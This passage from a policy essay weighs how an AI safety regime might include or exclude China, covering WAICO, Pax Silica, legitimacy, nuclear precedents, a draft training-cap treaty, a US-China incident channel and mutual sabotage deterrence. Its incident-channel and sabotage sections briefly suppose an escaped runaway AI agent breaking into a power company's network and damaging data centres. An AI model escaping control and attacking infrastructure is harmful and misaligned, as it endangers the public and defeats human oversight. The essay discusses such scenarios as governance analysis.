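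Sceptics can reply that WAICO looks more like a sales network. One of its functions is to match supply with demand, and China is the member with the most AI to supply. A diplomat from an Asian country, quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Beijing had presented its cheap open-source models as a public good at a UN meeting that month. Countries that build their public services on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards, which would give Beijing influence even if WAICO never issued a binding rule.

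WAICO's members could also help China campaign against export controls. Washington's November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founders of the organisation. These countries could want the requirement abolished even if they don't share China's politics.

China also needs WAICO less for safety than for trade. Beijing can make its own companies test for dangerous abilities just by changing its rules, but it needs an agreement with Washington to restrain American companies. The other members can report harm, and they have some say over which models companies may sell in their markets. But they have no frontier developers to regulate, and most would gain more from cheap access to AI than from limits on it.

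The texts therefore fit the second reading better. Governments often agree to useful rules for selfish reasons, so this is a weaker objection to China's participation in a safety regime than it may seem. Pax Silica also combines commercial aims with a contest for influence, so a standard that disqualified China's proposals for self-interest would disqualify the American ones too.

Beijing could ask WAICO to require developers to test models for weapons-related and cyber abilities before publishing their weights. Among the current members, the burden of such a rule would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, so the proposal would be difficult to explain as a bid for customers. If China supported the rule and published the test results, the favourable reading would become much more plausible. WAICO might instead spend its first years on training courses and data-centre contracts, which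 would do some good in the countries that received them but little to prevent severe harm.

### What Beijing would want in return for joining

China's first demand would probably be relief from export controls. Its officials and scholars have raised the issue for years, and the 2023 initiative made it a principle. On the earlier estimates, chip sales that doubled China's compute relative to America's would shorten the American lead by about three months, which would be a serious loss for a club that relied on that lead. If China accepted limits that others could verify, the lead would matter less and the loss might be acceptable. The two sides would also have to agree on the order in which chip sales and limits took effect, because Chinese buyers would keep the chips they had received even if their government later broke its promise.

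China would also expect to help write the rules. Its application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime has been pending since 2004, and it is unlikely to want to repeat that experience. The founding members of a new AI regime could offer China a vote from the beginning. If the regime required consensus, China could block any decision, so the founders would probably prefer a rule like WAICO's two-thirds majority. China has already accepted majority voting in WAICO, but the members there are friendlier to it.

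China would be willing to negotiate over inspections if every country faced them. It opposes foreign interference, yet it is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants. The convention applies the same rules to every party, and China has a say in the organisation that runs it. China would have much more reason to refuse a scheme in which inspectors from American allies visited Huawei's data centres while nobody inspected OpenAI's. It would also want any agreement to exclude military AI, and the United States might well agree.

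Taiwan would be a bigger problem for an AI regime than it was for nuclear and missile controls. A regime based on chips needs the cooperation of Taiwan's government, but Beijing objects when Taiwan takes part in international bodies as a state. The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" a few weeks after China joined in December 2001. An AI regime could use a similar formula, or let Taiwan apply the rules without a seat, as it already works with Pax Silica without having signed. Taiwan might reasonably want something in return for accepting the lesser status.

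China would probably also demand more training and computing power for developing countries, which would cost little compared with what American companies spend on data centres, and a formal link to the UN, which would cost even less. These concessions could help Beijing justify joining, but they wouldn't replace access to chips and chipmaking machines.

A regime led by European governments would have trouble offering that access. The US government controls sales of Nvidia's chips, and the MATCH Act would leave the Dutch government little freedom to offer ASML's machines in exchange for safety commitments.

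## Whether a regime without China would be seen as legitimate

Even if no terms can bring China in, a regime would still have to deal with other countries. Most have joined neither Pax Silica nor China's WAICO, and some of them host large data centres or lie on smuggling routes. Critics of a regime without China doubt that these countries would follow safety rules written by the United States and its allies.

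### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and using penalties or rewards to encourage compliance. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. That belief can be mistaken, so an institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

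Someone who accepts an institution's right to rule has a reason to comply even with rules they disagree with. Malaysia's government, for example, might think an inspectorate had set its threshold for large data centres too low, but still let the inspectors in because it accepted the inspectorate's right to set one.

Critics raise the moral objection that a club would make rules for countries that had no say in them, and the practical objection that those countries would then not help enforce the rules.

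### Rules made without those they bind

The moral objection is weak when a club regulates only its own developers. If the United States made OpenAI test its agents more carefully, foreigners would be safer and would bear none of the burden. The objection is much stronger when a club withholds chips or demands inspections abroad, because outsiders then bear the burden of a rule they didn't make.

China's consent would not fully answer the objection. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. If the United States and China wrote the rules together, the other 191 members of the United Nations would still have no say. Kumari worries that countries other than the two leading powers could end up living with systems shaped by decisions they did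 not make. Guterres's complaint about government by "a handful of countries" applies to a pact between two countries as much as to one among ten.

Buchanan and Keohane accept institutions that are less than perfectly just, since people disagree too much about justice and waiting for agreement would leave the world without institutions that could improve matters. But they want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's goals and get them revised. For instance, a club could publish its tests and answer criticism from Chinese scientists without giving China a vote.

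### The practical objection in three premises

The practical objection runs as follows:

1. The regime needs third countries to host inspected data centres, stop diverted chips and recognise its tests.
2. Third countries comply less with rules that they regard as a bloc's.
3. Without China, the rules look like a bloc's.

A regime that included the United States could inspect most of the AI compute outside China without involving any other country, because about 80% of that compute is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. A developer in California would also have to pass an American test whether or not Kenya recognised the result. Kenya's recognition would matter if the regime wanted other countries to turn away models that had failed.

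Stopping diverted chips is where third countries matter most, and WAICO's founders include three of the five countries that the US treats as diversion risks under its November rule.

The second premise is harder to test, because countries also comply out of self-interest or fear. Suppose a country complies when its gain from access to the regime's chips, plus the weight it gives to the regime's right to rule, is at least as large as what it loses by following the rules. If the gain is 5 and the loss is 4, it complies even if it gives the regime's authority no weight. If Huawei's exports reduce the gain to 3, it complies only if that weight is at least 1. If it resents the rules because it sees them as a bloc's, the weight could be −2, and it would refuse even with a gain of 5.

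This is roughly why Buchanan and Keohane expect support based on moral reasons to be more stable than support based on self-interest or coercion. A club with a near-monopoly on good chips can do without morally based support for now, but will need more of it as other suppliers appear.

### The nuclear bargain and the charge of a cartel

Nuclear suppliers have faced the same objection for half a century. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

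In 1975 seven nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to be cautious about selling technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which can be used for reactors or bombs. Many developing countries called the group a cartel. They had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for access to nuclear technology, and now suppliers could refuse them even if they complied. The suppliers could reply that the treaty didn't entitle anyone to a particular technology. But they also sold reactors and fuel, so they had a commercial interest, as well as a security interest, in keeping customers from making their own fuel.

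The suppliers published their guidelines in 1978. In the late 1990s, after the treaty's parties asked for more transparency, the suppliers also held open seminars on export controls. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with China voting in favor, went further and required every state to control exports of weapons-related materials.

Malaysia shows how much difference this made in one country that the suppliers needed. After the exposure of Khan's network, which had centrifuge parts made there, Malaysia took six years to pass a comprehensive export control law, in 2010. It took that long even though the Security Council's resolution had China's support and bound all states, which makes resentment of the suppliers a weaker explanation for the delay. Cost and a lack of trained officials probably mattered too. In July 2025 Malaysia used the same law to require permits for exporting American AI chips,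 although no international body had asked it to.

AI has no equivalent of this bargain, since states haven't promised restraint in exchange for a promise of chips from suppliers. A regime could offer dependable access to chips to any country that let inspectors into its large data centres. Experience with the nuclear treaty suggests that the regime should specify which chips it will supply, how many, and on what grounds a supplier may refuse, because the treaty's vague promise let each side accuse the other of breaking it.

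### Who has joined what

By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, including the EU, and WAICO had 38. Kazakhstan was the only state in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. About 130 of the UN's 193 members had therefore signed neither, or about 110 if the EU's signature counts for all its member states.

The table shows some of the states whose position is least obvious. The details on observers, invitations and absentees come from *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Sytnik, 2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Anna Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of eleven large emerging economies, and Russia is a founder of WAICO.

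| State | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed in June 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |
| Singapore | Signed in December 2025 | Considering an invitation |
| India | Signed in February 2026 | Outside |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed in early 2026 | Outside |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Uzbekistan | Outside | Signed in July 2026 |
| Bangladesh | Outside | Observer |
| Egypt, Saudi Arabia | Outside | Outside |

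Even China's partners are divided over WAICO. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed its agreement. Sytnik notes that the group's declaration at its Delhi summit in September welcomed China's annual AI conference but didn't mention WAICO, which was founded there. She thinks India might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions.

The United States and China both belong to the UN. In August 2025, its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments can coordinate their approaches. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) traces both to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted a year earlier. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before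 the first dialogue in Geneva.

### What states between the blocs want

Officials from these states mostly talk about access. According to RUSI, President Tokayev of Kazakhstan said in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence" and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure. His government had signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks earlier. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said American companies had the best chips and models, while China offered much cheaper open-source models. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, as quoted in Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

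Khodjaev spoke ten days after Reuters reported on the State Department's draft letter against joining both blocs. Kazakhstan did not comment publicly on its membership in both, but within days its academy of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform with the Chinese academy. Eurasianet takes this as a sign that Kazakhstan will not give in. The agreement may already have been under way, though, since scientific agreements usually take longer than four days to arrange.

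India has chosen the American side more clearly, but Bhandari expects it to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India ever shut Chinese firms out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, not at Washington's request. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have left their options open in different ways. Sytnik writes that Saudi Arabia builds its AI infrastructure through direct deals with American companies, while Egypt seems to want a free choice between American and Chinese offers.

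Access alone may not win public support. The Philippine government expects its Pax Silica industrial hub to create about 200,000 jobs and attract $70 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. But opponents say the site could displace farmers and fishers. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that activists were planning protests around President Trump's visit in November, and that Manila had yet to sign the framework agreement. Buchanan and Keohane point out that mass protests against the World Trade Organization politically damaged the governments that supported it. Inspected data centres could attract similar protests, especially if local people benefited little.

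### Whether China's absence makes a bloc

Pax Silica looks like a bloc largely because of how Washington runs it. The draft letter, meant for all 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity, warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*. American officials argue that overlapping commitments could undermine shared export controls and technology standards. The concern is reasonable for export controls, since a member with close ties to China might pass on restricted goods, but it is a poor reason to keep a country out of a safety regime. Kazakhstan, for example, could belong to both groups and still apply the same safety tests.

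A club could make the third premise less true by opening membership to any state that met a published standard, including China, and by applying the standard to American companies first. Beijing would probably still call it a bloc. Other governments might be less likely to agree if they saw American developers delay a release after a failed test. But the suspicion would be hard to remove as long as the same countries restricted China's access to chips regardless of what it did about safety.

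Some regimes founded by a few countries have overcome doubts about their legitimacy. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned military activity on the continent and allowed members to inspect one another's bases. In the 1980s Malaysia led a UN campaign against the treaty, which it saw as a rich countries' club. The continent stayed peaceful under the treaty, and more countries joined, including China in 1983 and Malaysia in 2011. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members, so the treaty never had to work without one of the two main rivals.

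The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a closer parallel to an AI safety regime without China. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and China joined only in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards. They had a reason to commit besides the group's results, since it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Outsiders may therefore have followed the rules for years before they thought the group had any right to make them.

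### The limits of including everyone

A universal body can be widely accepted but have too little power to act. In late September the UN panel published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, and its experts warned that the traditional model of safeguards was "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration indicating that the world needs an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres highlighted a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed dangerous thresholds. The UN has no such institution yet. It also has no chips to offer, which Sytnik gives as one reason for creating WAICO.

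Political bargaining can weaken even an advisory body. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. He says they lose authority if governments don't keep the two in balance.

A regime that included China would also lose some support. The Philippines has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, and Pax Silica appeals to Manila partly because it may tie the United States and its allies more closely to Philippine security. A Philippine government might not want Chinese inspectors in its data centres. Critics of Beijing's human rights record could object that a government which tests models for content threatening state power should not help to define dangerous AI. A regime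 could reduce this concern by covering only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would still lose some supporters in Manila, Taipei and Washington, and its members would have to judge whether China's cooperation mattered more than that support.

### Which tasks need wide acceptance

| Task | Whose cooperation it needs | How widely states must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Countries with frontier developers | Narrowly for the tests themselves; more widely if importers are to refuse models that fail |
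| Security of model weights | Countries whose data centres hold the weights | Narrowly |
| Incident reporting | Any country that a runaway agent or attack could reach | Widely, though the duty costs little |
| Limits on training | China and every country that could host a very large data centre | Widely |
| Denial to outsiders | Makers of chipmaking machines; for finished chips, transit countries too | Narrowly for machines, more widely for chips |

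The "narrow" group will grow as data centres spread. The National reports that the United States and the UAE plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If American developers run their best models there, the security of those models will depend partly on the UAE's government.

A regime also doesn't need a majority of the UN's members to be widely accepted. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore would do more to help it stop chip diversion than a hundred countries with no large data centres or chip trade. All three want to earn money from AI, and two of them have already joined China's organisation. If the regime made them choose between the blocs, it could lose the cooperation of the customs officers it needs most.

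## Arrangements between membership and exclusion

The founders of a safety regime could leave China out at first and negotiate with it later, or write the treaty with China as a co-founder. The United States and China could also settle for a few narrow agreements. Without any agreement, each government could still regulate its own developers to a similar standard, or threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects.

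### Build a lead, then negotiate

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. It expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that independent evaluators first work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate the pace of development, and that governments later seek an agreement that includes China. The democracies would keep withholding chips throughout.

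China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI, KPBS reported. The ministry wants the chip controls lifted, so its hostility was predictable, but the plan does offer China very little. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies".

A lead can make an agreement easier for one side and harder for the other. Suppose both sides agree to stop where they are, with the leader L months ahead, and that a cheat could make k months of progress before anyone noticed. The leader is safe only if L is at least k. The follower gains S from the reduced danger, but each month by which it stays behind costs it c, so it signs only if S is at least cL. An agreement is therefore possible when

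k ≤ L ≤ S/c.

If k is 6, S is 12 and c is 1, the lead has to be between 6 and 12 months. With a lead of 24 months, the follower would refuse unless it got something else, such as chips. Better inspections would lower k, so a smaller lead would be enough.

Anthropic's best reply is that the follower might expect to fall further behind without an agreement. A freeze would then help the follower, and the upper limit would disappear. So whether each side expects the gap to grow or shrink may matter more than its size. Beijing is investing in its own chips because it expects to catch up, and a large American lead would probably make it more willing to sign only if it lost that confidence.

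The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to both views. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up once an international system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused to accept the controls first and tested its own bomb three years later. The first agreement limiting strategic missiles came in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. But in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles after NATO deployed similar ones in Europe. This suggests that pressure can help when the stronger side also offers to give something up.

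Governments can restrict a rival's access to technology and still cooperate with that rival when the cooperation requires little of either side. Washington announced its restrictions on rented computing power only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the Chinese account of the meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Soviet Union likewise agreed to a hotline in 1963 and to missile limits in 1972 while CoCom's embargo was in force.

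A cap on training would be a harder test. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles, which it already had in large numbers, while the West withheld computers. China would have to limit its use of chips while the other side withheld them. China might reasonably suspect that the cap was another way to keep it behind, particularly as, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

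The plan also has no agreed point when "later" begins. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. Without such a point, each new advantage would be a reason to wait for a larger one. A club could avoid this by publishing its terms at the start, such as which chips China could buy if it accepted inspections.

### A treaty founded by both powers

In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition from the beginning. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could continue to use existing models.

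To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners would declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the cap. Members would also monitor chip factories and restrict research that could make training much more efficient, since better algorithms would let a developer do more within the same limit. They would check on that research partly through interviews and whistleblower protections, because a few people with a new algorithm are much harder to detect than a data centre.

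Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records and power use, but honest sellers' records would not show smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If 1% of them stayed hidden in one working cluster, they could reach the treaty's cap in under two days and carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six months. China would have the same worry about undeclared American chips, and there could be more of those because the United States has so many chips.

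The paper's argument for starting before every state has joined applies only to non-members with few chips, so it depends on China being a member. The chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 minutes. A coalition without China could impose the same cap on its own developers but would have no comparable way to stop China from exceeding it.

Co-founding the treaty would meet Beijing's demand for a role in writing the rules, and the same inspections would apply to both countries. Beijing would still have to accept being several months behind the United States for as long as the halt lasted. Washington would have to accept inspectors in American data centres and give up further progress by its own companies. Neither government has shown much interest. China's proposals contain no limits on training, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation",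 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Those proposing the treaty acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

The United States and China have made more progress on narrow agreements. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

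The current dialogue began within trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides discussed AI at their eighth round of economic and trade talks, held in the United States in September 2026. This arrangement is practical because the trade officials already meet regularly. But either side could delay the AI talks to gain something on tariffs or minerals, and the current trade truce runs only until January.

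After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), gives November as the date of the next exchange. Neither announcement defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

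Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

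#### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The main result on AI was the understanding that humans should remain involved in military decisions. It is known from Bessent's television interview on 20 November, and VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. At one point Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another he spoke only of major military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

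The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to prepare an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). None of these statements sets a threshold for using the incident channel or provides staff to run it.

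The military understanding would also be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people.

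#### What a channel can do

An incident channel would be less demanding because neither government would need to inspect the other's laboratories. Suppose an American company's agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Washington could tell Beijing which internet addresses the agent was using and what the developer was doing to stop it. Chinese engineers could block those addresses immediately and check whether the agent's behaviour matched the explanation. Beijing would still have to consider whether the warning was cover for a deliberate attack.

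For this reason, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency. Military channels have failed when Beijing was angry. In August 2022 China suspended several sets of military talks after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open, particularly if they used it every week for minor incidents.

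Military contacts have since recovered, but written agreements have been slow to follow. In September the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. By early December they were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum, partly because American officials disagreed with one another, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The leaders' next chance to settle the details of the AI channel is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

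### Similar rules without an agreement

Each country could also adopt its own rules and make them similar enough for developers to face comparable requirements. Countries could copy existing thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶. China's advisory standards propose registering the most capable systems but set no numerical threshold. China could add one without joining an international regime, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help China and the United States recognise each other's test results.

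Whether such rules last depends on how much a government gains by dropping its rules while the other keeps testing. Suppose each government gets a payoff of 3 if both test their models and 1 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A government that thinks the other will test with probability p expects 3p from testing and 1 + p from not testing, so it should test if p is at least one half.

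If a government got 4 instead of 2 by being the only one to skip the tests, it would do better not to test, however much the two governments trusted each other. Ordinary safety tests probably resemble the first case, because they cost little and prevent accidents that would hurt the country that runs them. Limits on training are closer to the second, since a secret violation could bring a large advantage. Parallel rules are therefore a reasonable way to spread common tests but a poor way to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

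This kind of cooperation has a nuclear precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both governments acted within weeks, whereas a treaty would have taken years. But the promises did not provide for inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

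China's adherence to the missile regime had a similar weakness, because Beijing copied the list of controlled goods but did not stop its companies from selling components. Foreign institutes can at least test open-weight Chinese models. For closed models, Beijing and Washington could publish their test methods and let each other's scientists repeat some tests under supervision. If China's regulators stopped enforcing their rules, the other countries would lose some reassurance, but they could continue their own tests and restrict Chinese models in their markets.

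### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a much harsher arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate others through superintelligence. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then openly attack data centres or their power supplies. Fear of this should stop either side from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading AI states.

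MAIM doesn't require a treaty or a promise from China, but each side must know what the other is doing and believe that an attack would work. If a state has an even chance of detecting a forbidden project in time, and an attack has an even chance of stopping it, the project survives three times out of four. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its security might accept those odds. Developers can also keep copies of their weights and spread their work across several sites, so an attack might delay them by only a few months.

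Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on its own judgement about a secret research project. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clearer and earlier line than the original proposal drew. The original proposal focuses on the point at which AI systems improve themselves with little human help, which a company might pass gradually or without knowing it.

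The Hugging Face break-in points to another danger. If a runaway agent damages a data centre, a country that expects sabotage may blame its rival and retaliate for an attack nobody ordered. The incident channel could reduce this risk, but each government would have less reason to believe the other's explanations if both had made sabotage part of their policy.

MAIM also doesn't do most of what a safety regime has to do. It gives a company no reason to test an ordinary model, and it can't recall published weights. Its threat of sabotage might even apply to Meta, where Wang, who co-wrote the proposal, is now chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If Meta tried to build such a system, its data centres would be obvious targets.

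### How the five designs compare

| Design | What it asks of China | What others can verify | What happens if China defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a lead, then negotiate | Nothing at first; later, safety commitments from behind | Chip sales and released models at first; later, whatever the agreement allows | The club keeps its chip controls but can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts |
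| Treaty founded by both powers | A halt to frontier training, declared chips and inspections | Declared clusters and factories; hidden chips and research with much more difficulty | The other members can resume training, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Prompt, honest warnings and someone to answer | Technical details of an incident, but not every failure to report one | Governments lose warning time and may mistake an accident for an attack |
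| Similar national rules | Tests and enforcement under Chinese law | Published rules and open-weight models; closed models only with China's help | Other countries keep their own rules and can restrict Chinese models |
| Threat of sabotage | No bid for dominance through superintelligence | Whatever intelligence agencies can find out | A rival attacks the project and risks war |

Most of these designs can operate together. A club that keeps its chip controls can still respond through an incident channel, and a treaty would work better if both countries already had similar tests. The sabotage policy is the hardest to combine with the rest. The addresses and power connections that inspectors need to monitor a data centre would also help an attacker disable it, so a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep them secret.
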